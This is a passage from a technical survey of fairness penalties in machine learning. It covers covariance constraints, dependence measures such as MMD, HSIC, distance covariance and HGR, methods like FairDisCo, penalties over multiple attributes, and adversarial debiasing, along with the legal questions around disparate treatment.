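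### A few extreme scores can cancel a large gap

The gap in decisions can be far larger than 25 points because the signed distances that Zafar and colleagues constrain have no upper or lower limit. For example, group 1 could have 99 people at +1 and one at −99, while group 0 has 99 people at −1 and one at +99. Both averages are zero, so the constraint is satisfied, but the classifier accepts 99% of group 1 and 1% of group 0.

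The same thing happens on a smaller scale in real data. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* calls people unusually far from the boundary *large-margin points*. Logistic regressions placed 7.61% of the people in Adult, 5.12% in COMPAS and 0.82% in Bank this far out. Almost all of them received positive predictions, so they raise a group's average much more than the same number of positive predictions closer to the boundary would. They also make the penalty unstable, since a few people can change its value a great deal from one sample to the next.

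A flexible model can satisfy a correlation constraint by changing a few people's scores by a large amount while leaving nearly all its decisions the same. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, using a method that can draw curved boundaries and has a setting for how complex they may be. Tightening the fairness limit reduced the gap in decisions for simpler models, but had no effect when they allowed complex boundaries. In these experiments, the complexity setting influenced fairness more than the fairness setting did. This is a reason not to generalise from the linear classifiers of Zafar and colleagues, where lower covariance did go with more equal selection rates.

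Two attempts to attach a guarantee to such constraints did not help much either. Donini and colleagues bound the true gap if the scores satisfy an extra condition, but a designer can check that condition only after training, when it is just as easy to measure the gap itself. Wu and colleagues put upper and lower bounds on the gap. On the artificial data, no classifier satisfied both bounds unless the permitted gap was above 1.13, which is more than the largest possible gap in rates, 1.

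### Repairs

The simplest repair is to limit how much any one person counts. A sigmoid function squeezes a distance d into the range from 0 to 1, and multiplying d by a number w > 1 first makes the function steeper. The penalty compares the groups' averages of sigmoid(w·d). If everyone's value is within γ of 0 or 1, each group's average is within γ of its selection rate, so the penalty's gap and the real gap differ by at most 2γ. The same surrogate study recommends this version and reports smaller gaps on Adult, Bank and COMPAS than with unbounded penalties, at similar accuracy.

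A very steep curve is almost flat away from the boundary, so it gives training little gradient there. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* uses a different curve, tanh(c · max(0, d)), with the same trade-off. This curve is exactly zero for everyone with a negative prediction, and approaches 1 for everyone with a positive one as c grows. On artificial data, the penalty based on it follows the true gap in decisions more closely than the covariance does. But because the curve is flat for all negative predictions, the penalty gets its gradient only from people whom the model currently accepts.

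The surrogate study also tested two other repairs. The first multiplied the penalty's values for one group by a factor, recalculated repeatedly during training so that the penalty's gap matched the real one. This helped the unbounded penalties but sometimes made the bounded ones slightly less fair. The second balanced the groups in the training data by discarding people from the larger group or duplicating people in the smaller one. This made the results fairer but sometimes reduced accuracy.

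Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg took a different route, and kept the imperfect penalty but stopped relying on its value. Their method, SearchFair, measures the actual gap in decisions and uses the penalty only to push the model in one direction or the other:

1. Train with a small λ, which usually leaves the model favouring one group.
2. Train with a λ large enough to make the model favour the other group. The penalty has no absolute value, so it does not stop at equality.
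3. Train with a λ halfway between, measure the gap in decisions, and keep the half of the range in which the favoured group changes.
4. Repeat. They used ten rounds.

Under mild conditions, the gap provably changes continuously with λ, so if it is positive at one end of the range and negative at the other, it must be zero somewhere in between. One of these conditions is that the training problem is strongly convex, which means it has a single best solution. The result therefore doesn't apply to ordinary neural networks, whose training problems are not strongly convex.

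SearchFair reached gaps very close to zero on all six datasets tested, and only a non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues matched it. The covariance constraints did reasonably well with linear models on Adult and a Dutch census dataset, but usually worse with flexible models. On CelebA they hardly helped with either type of model. On Adult, however, every method that equalised the selection rates ended up close to predicting the same answer for everyone, so measuring the gap better did not reduce the accuracy lost by closing it.

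### Fairer outputs can make the group easier to read

A penalty on the output can even add demographic information to the representation. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on CelebA with a penalty on the squared gap between the groups' average sigmoid scores. This penalty is bounded, like those just described, and acts only on the final score.

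They chose nine of the CelebA labels and ran 72 experiments, one for each ordered pair, with one label as the target and the other as the protected attribute. In each, they trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, at twelve values of λ from 0 to 30. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from the last layer. They excluded networks whose penalty was so strong that the network gave almost everyone the same answer.

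In 71 of the 72 experiments, the probe tended to become more accurate as λ rose. This trend was statistically significant in 62 of them, and the opposite trend in the remaining experiment was not significant. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was "male", the probe's accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%. The same pattern appeared in a smaller network, in a second face dataset, and with a method that changes some training labels instead of adding a penalty.

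The example of the eight people helps explain this. Lowering every score in group 1 by 0.2 equalised the averages and kept the ranking within each group, but it required knowing who was in group 1. Separate thresholds for each group work in the same way, and Lipton and colleagues proved that they give the most accurate decisions for a given limit on the demographic parity gap. A network without S as an input has to infer the group to imitate these thresholds, and the better it infers the group, the closer it can get. The penalty does not prevent this. It constrains only one weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers in the last layer of a ResNet50, so the group can still be easy to read from other weighted sums.

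Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues tested this explanation by building the group correction openly. They trained a network with two final steps, or heads, on the same last layer. One head, f, predicts the target, and the other, g, predicts the group. They then combined the two:

F = f + a₁ · g + a₂,

where a₁ sets how far to shift people according to their inferred group and a₂ moves the threshold for everyone. Because both heads are weighted sums of the same numbers, F is also a single weighted sum. The merged network therefore has exactly the same structure as a penalised one. For "attractive" and "male", it reproduced the penalised network's decisions about as well as a second penalised network trained from a different random start.

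They then tested how much the inferred group affected each person's result by replacing each person's g with the median value for the other group and counting the changed decisions. For the fairest networks predicting "attractive", up to 30% of people got a different result, while retraining from a new random start changed only about 7% of decisions. For "smiling", the penalty had reduced the gap only from 15 points to 10, and few decisions changed, so they could not tell whether the network was treating groups differently.

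This matters legally in the United States, where discrimination law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, from *disparate impact*, a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more. The 80% rule concerns disparate impact. Since 1991, Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, has also forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests, even to correct an imbalance. Many researchers had assumed that a model cannot commit disparate treatment if it never receives S when making decisions. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues argue that this is no defence if the model infers the group from a photograph. Their two-headed network explicitly adjusts scores by inferred sex, and they argue that a court could treat a penalised network the same way if it makes practically the same decisions.

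Legal scholars disagree about whether a fairness penalty in training is disparate treatment. Kroll and colleagues considered it safest to build fairness into the original design, as a training penalty does, because that is less likely to count as disparate treatment than adjusting scores afterwards. Bent, however, argued that using racial data with any fairness constraint shows an intention to treat races differently. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues think the answer depends on the particular system and its data. They mention a possible defence for cases where the training labels are biased. Two people with similar scores from the unpenalised model may then not be in the same situation, which would make different decisions about them easier to justify. They limit their claim to some methods on some datasets, and call for legal reform that would explicitly allow fair machine-learning techniques.

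They did not test penalties on the representation, and did not expect the same result there, because those penalties remove group information directly from the last layer. With zero covariance in that layer, the theorem rules out a linear g that predicts the group. But the network could still infer the group in an earlier layer and subtract the correction before it computes Z. They left open whether this happens. Running the same probe on every layer of a network with a penalty on its last layer could check this.

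## Which stronger measures can replace plain correlation?

A covariance penalty compares only the groups' means. Maximum mean discrepancy, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, distance covariance and maximal correlation can each replace it in the training loss. With suitable settings, each is zero only if the representation Z has the same distribution in every group, a property called *marginal invariance*. No probe of any kind can then predict the group from Z better than by always guessing the same group.

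We can compare these measures on the last section's example, where Z is −1 or +1 in group 1 and always 0 in group 0, and the two groups are the same size.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares pairs of people. It needs a *kernel*, a function k(z, z′) that scores how similar two representations are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance, more quickly if γ is large. Let z₁ and z₁′ be two random people from group 1, and z₀ and z₀′ two from group 0. Then

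MMD² = E[k(z₁, z₁′)] + E[k(z₀, z₀′)] − 2·E[k(z₁, z₀)].

If both groups have the same distribution, people are on average as similar across groups as within them, and MMD² is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the example with γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.51 within group 1, 1 within group 0 and 0.37 between the groups, so MMD² is 0.51 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77.

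Louizos and colleagues applied the MMD penalty to a learned representation in their 2016 variational fair autoencoder. A later section compares its effect on accuracy on the Adult dataset with that of a correlation penalty. Computing MMD for a batch of n people takes about n² kernel values, whereas computing the covariance takes one pass through the batch. The designer also has to choose the kernel parameter γ. At γ = 0.01, every pair in the example looks almost equally similar, and MMD² falls from 0.77 to 0.0003.

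### How HSIC connects to the covariance penalty

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005, uses one kernel k for Z and another kernel l for S. It therefore also works when S is a number such as age. For three random people with values (z, s), (z′, s′) and (z″, s″),

HSIC = E[k(z, z′)·l(s, s′)] + E[k(z, z′)]·E[l(s, s′)] − 2·E[k(z, z′)·l(s, s″)].

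The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) is large when people with similar representations Z also tend to have similar values of the demographic attribute S. With Gaussian kernels, it is zero only if Z and S are independent. Like MMD, it requires computing about n² kernel values for a batch of n people.

With the simplest possible kernels, HSIC is the covariance penalty. Let k be the product z·z′, summed over coordinates, and let l be s·s′. The three expectations become

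- E[k(z, z′)·l(s, s′)] = Σ_j E[Z_j·S]²
- E[k(z, z′)]·E[l(s, s′)] = Σ_j E[Z_j]²·E[S]²
- E[k(z, z′)·l(s, s″)] = Σ_j E[Z_j·S]·E[Z_j]·E[S].

Adding the first two and subtracting twice the last gives a perfect square for each coordinate:

HSIC = Σ_j (E[Z_j·S] − E[Z_j]·E[S])² = Σ_j Cov(Z_j, S)².

If S has two values and l stays linear, HSIC equals p²(1 − p)²·MMD² for any kernel k, where p is the share of people in group 1. In the example, this is 0.77/16, or 0.048. The factor that weakened the covariance penalty for small groups therefore weakens HSIC too.

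The choice of kernel determines which group differences the penalty covers. The kernel (1 + z·z′)² compares second moments as well as means, and its MMD² in the example is 1. With a Gaussian kernel and γ near zero, MMD² is approximately 2γ times the squared gap in means, which is the covariance penalty up to a constant. Raising γ gradually brings in the other differences between the groups.

### Distance covariance

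Distance covariance, which Székely and colleagues introduced in 2007, has the same form as HSIC but uses distances instead of similarities:

V²(Z, S) = E[|z − z′|·|s − s′|] + E|z − z′|·E|s − s′| − 2·E[|z − z′|·|s − s″|].

Squared distance covariance is zero only if Z and S are independent, provided the average distances are finite, and it doesn't require choosing a kernel width. In the example, it equals 0.5 + 0.375 − 0.75 = 0.125.

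Huang and Liu (2024), in *Bridging Fairness Gaps*, compute it from a batch with two tables of pairwise distances. In the training step shown earlier, these lines would replace the penalty block:

```
A = pairwise_distances(Z)         # n rows, n columns
B = pairwise_distances(s)
A = A - row_means(A) - column_means(A) + mean(A)
B = B - row_means(B) - column_means(B) + mean(B)
pen = mean(A * B)
```

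This estimate is never negative, so chance alone makes it positive in a small batch. Huang and Liu proved that it approaches the true value as the batch grows. Their bound contains unspecified constants, so a designer cannot use it to work out how large a batch has to be.

Distance covariance, V²(Z, S), still depends on scale, but less than squared covariance does. Dividing Z by ten divides the distance covariance by ten and the squared covariance by a hundred. Dividing V²(Z, S) by the square root of V²(Z, Z)·V²(S, S) removes this dependence and gives the *distance correlation*.

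### Maximal correlation

The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation keeps the Pearson correlation but first transforms both variables in whatever way makes it largest:

HGR(Z, S) = max over functions f and g of corr(f(Z), g(S)).

HGR is 0 only if Z and S are independent, and 1 if some pair of functions makes f(Z) and g(S) identical. In the example, f(Z) = Z² gives a value of 1. When S has only two values, g can only rescale it, so HGR is the correlation between S and the output of the best possible probe.

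HGR is a maximum over infinitely many functions, so nobody can compute it exactly for continuous data. Also, if everyone in a batch has a different Z, some jagged function f reproduces each person's S exactly, and the estimated HGR is 1 even when Z and S are unrelated. Every practical estimator therefore restricts f and g, and the restriction determines how much computation the estimator needs and what errors it makes.

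| Measure | Value in the example | Work for a batch of n people |
|---|---|---|
| Squared covariance | 0 | proportional to n |
| MMD², γ = 1 | 0.77 | proportional to n² |
| HSIC, same kernel for Z, linear for S | 0.048 | proportional to n² |
| Distance covariance, V² | 0.125 | proportional to n² |
| HGR | 1 | depends on the estimator |

### FairDisCo

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning*, designed a method called FairDisCo that learns Z without any labels Y, so that others can use it for tasks not yet chosen. It is a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of two networks. The encoder takes a person's features x and attribute s, and outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of Z. These describe a small Gaussian cloud instead of a single point. The method draws Z at random from the cloud, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from Z and s. Since the decoder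 receives s directly, Z does not have to carry it. Training minimises

reconstruction error + KL + λ·V²(Z, S).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each person's cloud is from a standard normal distribution. This term also constrains the scale of Z.

Earlier autoencoders of this kind penalised an upper bound on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing Z reveals about S. The bound that is easy to compute covers everything Z reveals about x and s together, so lowering it also removes useful information about the person. A tighter bound needs an adversary to estimate it. Liu and colleagues instead penalise the squared distance between two densities, the actual joint density of Z and S and the one they would have if they were independent:

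V²(Z, S) = Σ_s ∫ (p(z, s) − p(z)·p(s))² dz.

If S has K categories, this becomes

V²(Z, S) = Σ_k p_k²·(1 − p_k)² · ∫ (p(z | S = k) − p(z | S ≠ k))² dz,

where p_k is the share of people in category k.

The integral has an exact formula because each group's density is the average of its members' Gaussian clouds. For two people i and j, let G_ij be the integral of the product of their clouds. It equals a Gaussian density with variance σ_i² + σ_j², evaluated at the difference between their means. The whole integral is then

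(average G within category k) + (average G outside it) − 2·(average G across the two).

Liu and colleagues show that the exact MMD between the two groups, with a Gaussian kernel, has the same form as their penalty, except that it adds 1/(2γ) to each variance and multiplies by a constant. Their penalty is therefore the limit of MMD, up to that constant, as the kernel's width shrinks to zero. The computation per batch grows with K·d·n², where d is the number of coordinates.

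FairDisCo, by Liu and colleagues, uses a measure they call distance covariance, but it differs from the standard statistic of that name by Székely and colleagues. The standard statistic compares characteristic functions, the Fourier transforms of the densities, and gives most weight to low frequencies, which correspond to broad differences between the distributions. FairDisCo compares the densities directly, which amounts to weighting all frequencies equally. It therefore requires a formula for the density, while the standard statistic requires only distances between people.

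Doubling Z doubles the standard statistic but divides the FairDisCo penalty by 2^d, or 256 for the eight coordinates that Liu and colleagues used. The integral of a squared density can also be tiny in eight dimensions, about 0.00004 for a standard normal distribution. These small values may be one reason Liu and colleagues searched penalty weights from 1 up to 10 billion.

Liu and colleagues proved that their measure is at most a constant times the mutual information. This does not imply that a small penalty ensures little mutual information, the guarantee a designer would want. They also bounded the covariance between any function of Z and any function of S, but the bound is infinite for a rule that accepts everyone beyond some threshold, unless Z stays within a limited region.

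### FairDisCo's results

Liu and colleagues tested FairDisCo on Adult, with sex as S, and on Heritage Health, a set of 115,143 patient records. For Heritage Health, S was whether the patient was over 75, and the task was to predict a hospital stay in the following year. They trained random forests, which are nonlinear classifiers, on the finished representations to predict both Y and S. They ran the experiment ten times at each penalty weight.

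On Adult, FairDisCo came close to removing all information about sex. Its demographic parity gap was 0.0064 and the probe's AUROC for sex was 0.503, compared with 0.0110 and 0.510 for competing methods. At that level of fairness, its AUROC for predicting income was 14.9% higher than that of FFVAE, which trains an adversary, and 13.5% higher than that of CPF, which uses the easy bound on mutual information. It also did better than the autoencoder with the MMD penalty, which estimates MMD from random draws of Z.

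Heritage Health was a much weaker test of fair decisions than Adult, because age was only weakly related to the outcome. Liu and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the sensitive attribute and the outcome at 0.007, compared with 0.025 on Adult. Every method had a demographic parity gap below 0.002, and FairDisCo's advantage was that its representation revealed less about age.

FairDisCo's heavy computation limits where designers can use it. In Huang and Liu's tests on the Adult dataset, it took 6 minutes 22 seconds to train, compared with 56 seconds for an unpenalised model and 59 seconds for one penalised with standard distance covariance. They left FairDisCo out of their image experiments because its density calculation became impractical in high dimensions.

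### Adding the label back

A representation learned without the label Y may discard information that a particular task needs. *Predictive Fair Representation Learning with Variational Autoencoders* (Yamada, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026) extends FairDisCo to cases where the label is already available. The extended method, PdFairDisCo, adds a *triplet loss*, which compares each person with one other person who has the same label and one who has a different label. The loss penalises the model unless the person with the same label is closer to them in Z, by a set margin, than the person with a different label.

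They tested it on Adult, COMPAS and the credit datasets German and Default, with sex as the attribute throughout. All figures in the table are percentages, and the probe predicts sex from Z.

| Dataset | Share of the larger sex | Accuracy on Y: FairDisCo | Accuracy on Y: PdFairDisCo | Probe accuracy: FairDisCo | Probe accuracy: PdFairDisCo | Probe accuracy: plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
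| Adult | 67 | 79.8 | 83.5 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 93.1 |
| COMPAS | 81 | 58.5 | 63.2 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 99.9 |
| Default | 60 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 55.7 | 56.1 | 84.9 |
| German | 69 | 68.7 | 70.7 | 50.2 | 62.0 | 66.2 |

The triplet loss made predictions more accurate on all four datasets. On Adult it matched a random forest trained on the raw features, which reached 83.1%. The probe's accuracy at predicting sex cannot rank the fair representations in the table, because on every one of them the probe does worse than always guessing the larger sex. Yamada and colleagues treat 50% as the ideal accuracy for the probe. On German, which has only 1,000 people, the probe does worse than that constant guess even on the plain autoencoder.

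Using the label information also reduced the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates on Adult from 0.329 to 0.066, perhaps because a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors that could be unequally distributed. On German, the sum rose from 0.439 to 0.522.

Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, dropped the autoencoder and used the standard distance covariance for both goals. A representation is *sufficient* if it keeps everything in the features that bears on Y. Their method minimises

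−α·V(Z, Y) + (1 − α)·V(Z, S) + 0.001·D(Z),

where V is the distance covariance. The first term rewards dependence on the label, and the second penalises dependence on the sensitive attribute. D measures how far Z is from a standard normal distribution, which stops training from changing V merely by rescaling Z. The weight α runs from just above 0 to 1, where only the label counts.

Zhou and colleagues prove that if Y and S are independent, the ideal solution satisfies both goals at any α. When Y and S depend on each other, α sets how much of their shared information to keep. On Adult, varying α from 0.1 to 1 moved the demographic parity gap between about 4 and 18 percentage points, while the error rate stayed between about 16% and 17%. On Heritage Health, they divided patients into eight age groups and predicted an index of illness. The gap ranged from almost zero to about 60 points, and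 the error rate from about 18% to 34%. Heritage Health had looked easy in the FairDisCo experiment, but accuracy fell much more here, where the label depends on age.

In a third test, on 393,000 online biographies, they predicted each person's profession from a trained language model's embeddings. At α = 0.5, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.4%, and the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 16.3 to 12.7 points. INLP, a concept erasure method, reduced the gap to 7.9 points but lowered accuracy to 74.3%.

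### Conditional distance covariance

All these penalties aim at demographic parity. Huang and Liu also built one for equalized odds, using *conditional distance covariance*, which measures the dependence between predictions and S among people with the same true label. For each person in the batch, the method computes a distance covariance that weights everyone else by how close their label is to that person's. It then averages the results, giving more weight to common labels.

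A Gaussian kernel, whose width depends on the batch size, measures how close two people's labels are. With labels of 0 and 1 and a batch of 256, someone with the opposite label gets less than 2% of the weight given to someone with the same label, so the penalty is nearly the same as computing a separate distance covariance for each label. The kernel matters more when the label is numeric rather than binary.

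Huang and Liu raise λ after each pass through the data by an amount proportional to the remaining penalty. Since that penalty is never negative, λ never decreases.

They tested both penalties on CelebA photographs, with "attractive" as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute S. Gaps are in percentage points, and the equalized odds gap is the average of the gaps for the two true labels.

| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
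|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 82.2% | 20.5 | 39.7 |
| HGR penalty of Mary and colleagues | 80.4% | 1.2 | 24.7 |
| Distance covariance | 80.6% | 0.6 | 24.1 |
| Conditional distance covariance | 80.3% | 0.3 | 24.4 |

Ordinary distance covariance should push towards equal selection rates, but at the reported setting it left a gap of 24 points and almost equalised the error rates instead. A measure that is zero only under independence doesn't guarantee equal selection rates if training leaves it well above zero. Training took 44 minutes 38 seconds without a penalty, 45 minutes 38 seconds with distance covariance, and 54 minutes 59 seconds with the conditional version.

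### Continuous attributes such as age

Laws against discrimination also cover age, which has no natural groups. A designer can split people at a cutoff, as in the Bank dataset, but the result depends on the cutoff chosen. Covariance with age in years needs no cutoff, but it measures only the linear trend. If a lender's scores rise until middle age and then fall, the covariance can be zero. HSIC, distance covariance and HGR also work with age in years, and they can detect this kind of pattern.

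Mary and colleagues (2019) turned HGR into a training penalty for such attributes. They used an upper bound, the chi-squared divergence, which compares the joint distribution of score and attribute with the distribution under independence. To estimate the two distributions from a sample, they smoothed the data and evaluated the result on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Grari and colleagues (2020) replaced the smoothing with two neural networks that learn f and g during training, while the main model is trained to keep their correlation low.

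Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, treated categorical and numerical variables separately. When both variables are categorical, their method builds a matrix with entries P(z, s) / √(P(z)·P(s)). Its largest singular value (a measure of how much a matrix can stretch a vector) is always 1, and the second largest is exactly the HGR correlation. There is no need to approximate f and g, and a single matrix decomposition gives the fair features.

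For continuous variables, Lee and colleagues also train two networks, but with a simpler objective called Soft-HGR:

E[f(Z)·g(S)] − ½·tr(cov(f(Z))·cov(g(S))).

HGR requires f and g to have a variance of one, which is awkward to enforce during training. Soft-HGR instead subtracts a term that discourages large variances. For a single pair of functions, its maximum is half the squared HGR correlation. Training alternates one step for the model with five steps for f and g.

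They tested Soft-HGR on Communities and Crime, where each record is an American community, the target is its crime rate, and S is the percentage of Black residents. For equalized odds, Soft-HGR did not beat the method of Mary and colleagues when unfairness was measured with an estimate of HGR, but it did modestly better when unfairness was measured with mutual information. It was also about five times faster.

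In another experiment, Lee and colleagues took a network trained without a penalty and gave it five more gradient steps, using only ten communities for which S was available. Soft-HGR then did better on both metrics. This could help an organisation that can collect sensitive data from only a few people.

Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, object that the neural method overfits and gives different answers on each run. They restrict f and g to polynomials, so that f(a) = α₁a + α₂a² + … up to a degree the designer chooses. A higher degree can only raise the estimate, so the designer can increase the degree until the gain is negligible. On three benchmark datasets, including age and income in Adult, the gain became negligible at about degree 3. A faster variant transforms only one variable at a time, which reduces the problem to ordinary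 least squares.

They first compared the estimators on artificial data with known relationships. The method of Mary and colleagues often underestimated the correlation. The neural networks overestimated it for points scattered around a circle, and their learned functions did poorly on new points from the same distribution. The fast variant failed on the circle because neither coordinate is a function of the other. The full polynomial method was close to the true value in every case except one rapidly oscillating curve.

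They then trained networks with an upper limit on HGR, raising λ automatically whenever the model exceeded it. The table shows validation scores, with training time in brackets. The score is AUROC for Adult and R², the share of variance explained, for the other datasets.

| Task and sensitive attribute | HGR limit | No penalty | Polynomials | Fast variant | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
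| Adult: income, with age | 0.2 | 0.91 (15 s) | 0.88 (57 s) | 0.87 (22 s) | 0.88 (73 s) |
| Communities: violent crime, with share of white residents | 0.3 | 0.52 (6 s) | 0.27 (39 s) | 0.27 (12 s) | 0.28 (60 s) |
| US Census: child poverty, with income | 0.4 | 0.69 (32 s) | 0.20 (70 s) | 0.22 (38 s) | 0.19 (88 s) |

The choice of estimator hardly affected predictive performance, so the main gains from polynomials were stable estimates and shorter training than with neural networks. On Communities, all three methods exceeded the limit on validation data, with the polynomials reaching 0.37, the fast variant 0.36 and the neural networks 0.46. Giuliani and Lombardi do not rank the methods by fairness because each value comes from the method's own estimate of HGR. The training comparison did not include the method of Mary and colleagues.

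### Several attributes at once

Suppose a model makes these decisions about four groups of equal size:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Men | all accepted | all rejected |
| Women | all rejected | all accepted |

Half the men and half the women are accepted, and so are half of the Black and half of the white applicants. The decisions are independent of sex and race taken separately, so even HGR is zero for each attribute, but the two together determine every decision. Kearns and colleagues named this problem *fairness gerrymandering* in 2018.

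The penalty therefore has to use the attributes jointly. For categorical attributes, a designer can treat each combination as its own group, or add the product of the two attributes to a covariance penalty. This becomes difficult with many attributes or with continuous ones such as age. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) proposes two penalties based on distance covariance that also work in those cases.

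*Concatenated distance covariance* joins all the attributes into one vector and computes the distance covariance between that vector and the predictions. In the example above it is about 0.073, although the distance covariance is zero for sex alone and for race alone. *Joint distance covariance* adds up the dependence among all the variables, including dependence between the attributes. If age and ethnicity are related in the data, changing the model cannot remove that relationship, so the penalty cannot reach zero and a large λ can make training unstable. Both penalties take time proportional to n², while an earlier kernel method for mixed attributes took time proportional to n³.

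The 2025 paper tested both on COMPAS with sex, four categories of ethnicity, and age in years. The network received these attributes as inputs. The table gives averages over ten runs on validation data:

- *Prediction error* is a score for predicted probabilities, where lower is better and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25.
- *Divergence* measures how far the distribution of predictions in each subgroup is from the overall distribution, with age in three bands.
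- *Explained variance* is the share of the variance in predictions that the subgroup averages account for.

| λ | Concatenated: error | Divergence | Explained variance | Joint: error | Divergence | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2152 | 0.194 | 34% | 0.2152 | 0.194 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.2169 | 0.050 | 22% | 0.2199 | 0.029 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.2193 | 0.032 | 17% | 0.2223 | 0.021 | 10% |
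| 40 | 0.2215 | 0.024 | 12% | 0.2242 | 0.019 | 8% |
| 60 | 0.2228 | 0.022 | 10% | 0.2254 | 0.019 | 7% |
| 80 | 0.2239 | 0.021 | 9% | 0.2265 | 0.020 | 7% |

At λ = 10, the concatenated penalty had already cut the divergence by three quarters, while the error rose by less than 1%. By λ = 80, the model had lost about a quarter of its advantage over a constant prediction with the concatenated penalty, and about a third with the joint one. With the joint penalty, the divergence also rose slightly after λ = 40, which the paper attributes to the link between age and ethnicity.

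The same λ has a different strength in each penalty, so a fair comparison is between models with equal divergence. At equal divergence, the joint penalty gave the smaller error over most of the range. The final test used λ = 25 for the concatenated penalty and λ = 10 for the joint one, which gave similar divergences on the validation data. Accuracy on new people was 66.3% without a penalty, 63.2% with the concatenated penalty and 64.6% with the joint one. The share of variance explained by subgroup fell from 25% to 9% and 10%, respectively, but statistical tests still rejected independence in both cases.

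On a second dataset, of 100,000 French car insurance policies, the concatenated penalty gave the smaller error at equal divergence. The attributes were sex and region, which were unrelated in these data. The model did not receive either as an input, since EU law forbids insurers to price by sex. Setting λ to 40 cut the divergence from 0.028 to 0.002 and raised the prediction error by only 0.5%.

Combining attributes also leaves very few people in some subgroups. The COMPAS training data included about 5,000 people, of whom 71 were over 65, and five of those were men in the "other" ethnic category. Noticeable differences in predictions remained among the youngest and oldest defendants in some subgroups. Most batches contain nobody from the smallest subgroups, so the penalty can have little effect on them.

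## How do correlation penalties compare with adversarial debiasing?

*Adversarial debiasing* trains a model against a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict S from what the model has computed. Zemel and colleagues had abandoned this approach as unstable. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues popularized training networks against each other, using one to generate images and another to spot the fakes, and Edwards and Storkey soon applied the idea to demographic parity. A correlation penalty also trains a model against an adversary, but a very simple one.

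### One step of adversarial training

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, describe a model with three parts. The encoder turns a person's features into Z, the predictor turns Z into a score for Y, and the adversary turns Z into a guess about S. One training step goes like this:

1. The encoder computes Z for a batch of people, and the predictor and the adversary compute their outputs from it.
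2. The adversary's weights change so that its guesses about S become more accurate.
3. The predictor's weights change so that its scores for Y become more accurate.
4. The encoder's weights change in response to both. The predictor's gradient reaches the encoder as usual. The adversary's gradient shows how to change Z so that S becomes easier to predict, and the training code multiplies it by −λ on the way, which pushes Z in the opposite direction.

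Step 4 is called *gradient reversal*. The encoder therefore minimises

prediction loss − λ · adversary's loss,

while the adversary minimises its own loss. Here λ plays the role of the penalty weight.

The fairness criterion depends on whose data the adversary is trained on. Training it on everyone aims at demographic parity. Training it only on people whose true label is positive aims at equal opportunity, because the encoder then has to hide S only among them. When Beutel and colleagues tested this on Adult with a small network, an adversary trained only on high earners did most to equalise results among high earners, and one trained only on low earners did most among low earners.

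An adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women made the model much fairer than one trained on the dataset's own proportions. Its results also varied less over ten runs, but it reduced accuracy more. In most cases, recording the sex of only 500 people, 1.5% of the training data, significantly affected fairness.

### An adversary on the representation or on the output

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, proved why an adversary on Z protects against classifiers that nobody has built yet. Suppose the adversary guesses "group 1" or "group 0", and its score is

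(share of group 1 it identifies) + (share of group 0 it identifies) − 1.

An adversary that always makes the same guess scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If a classifier built on Z accepts 40% of group 1 and 25% of group 0, an adversary that guesses "group 1" whenever the classifier accepts someone is right about 40% of group 1 and 75% of group 0. It scores 0.40 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.15, which is the classifier's demographic parity gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as high, so its score is an upper limit on the gap of every classifier that uses Z. A weak adversary's score gives no such limit.

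An adversary that sees only the decisions can do no better than copy them, so its best score equals the gap. Madras and colleagues point out that training against such an adversary is equivalent to adding the gap to the loss as a penalty.

They tested the difference on Heritage Health, with S showing whether a patient was over 70. They trained an encoder, froze it, and then trained ordinary classifiers on Z to predict ten kinds of insurance claim that the encoder had not been trained on. The gap in error rates between age groups was on average about 20% smaller than for classifiers trained on the raw data, and the method was the fairest of five on seven of the ten tasks. An adversary that saw only the score and the label did no better than a standard fairness penalty. Even with the adversary on Z, a probe could still predict the age group with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for an unpenalised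 model and about 74% for always guessing "younger".

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, give the adversary the model's output score, and also the true label if the aim is equalized odds. They add one step to gradient reversal. A change that improves the prediction may also help the adversary, so they first remove the part of the prediction gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Then they subtract a multiple of the adversary's gradient as usual.

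On Adult, this lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression from 86.0% to 84.5% and nearly equalised the error rates:

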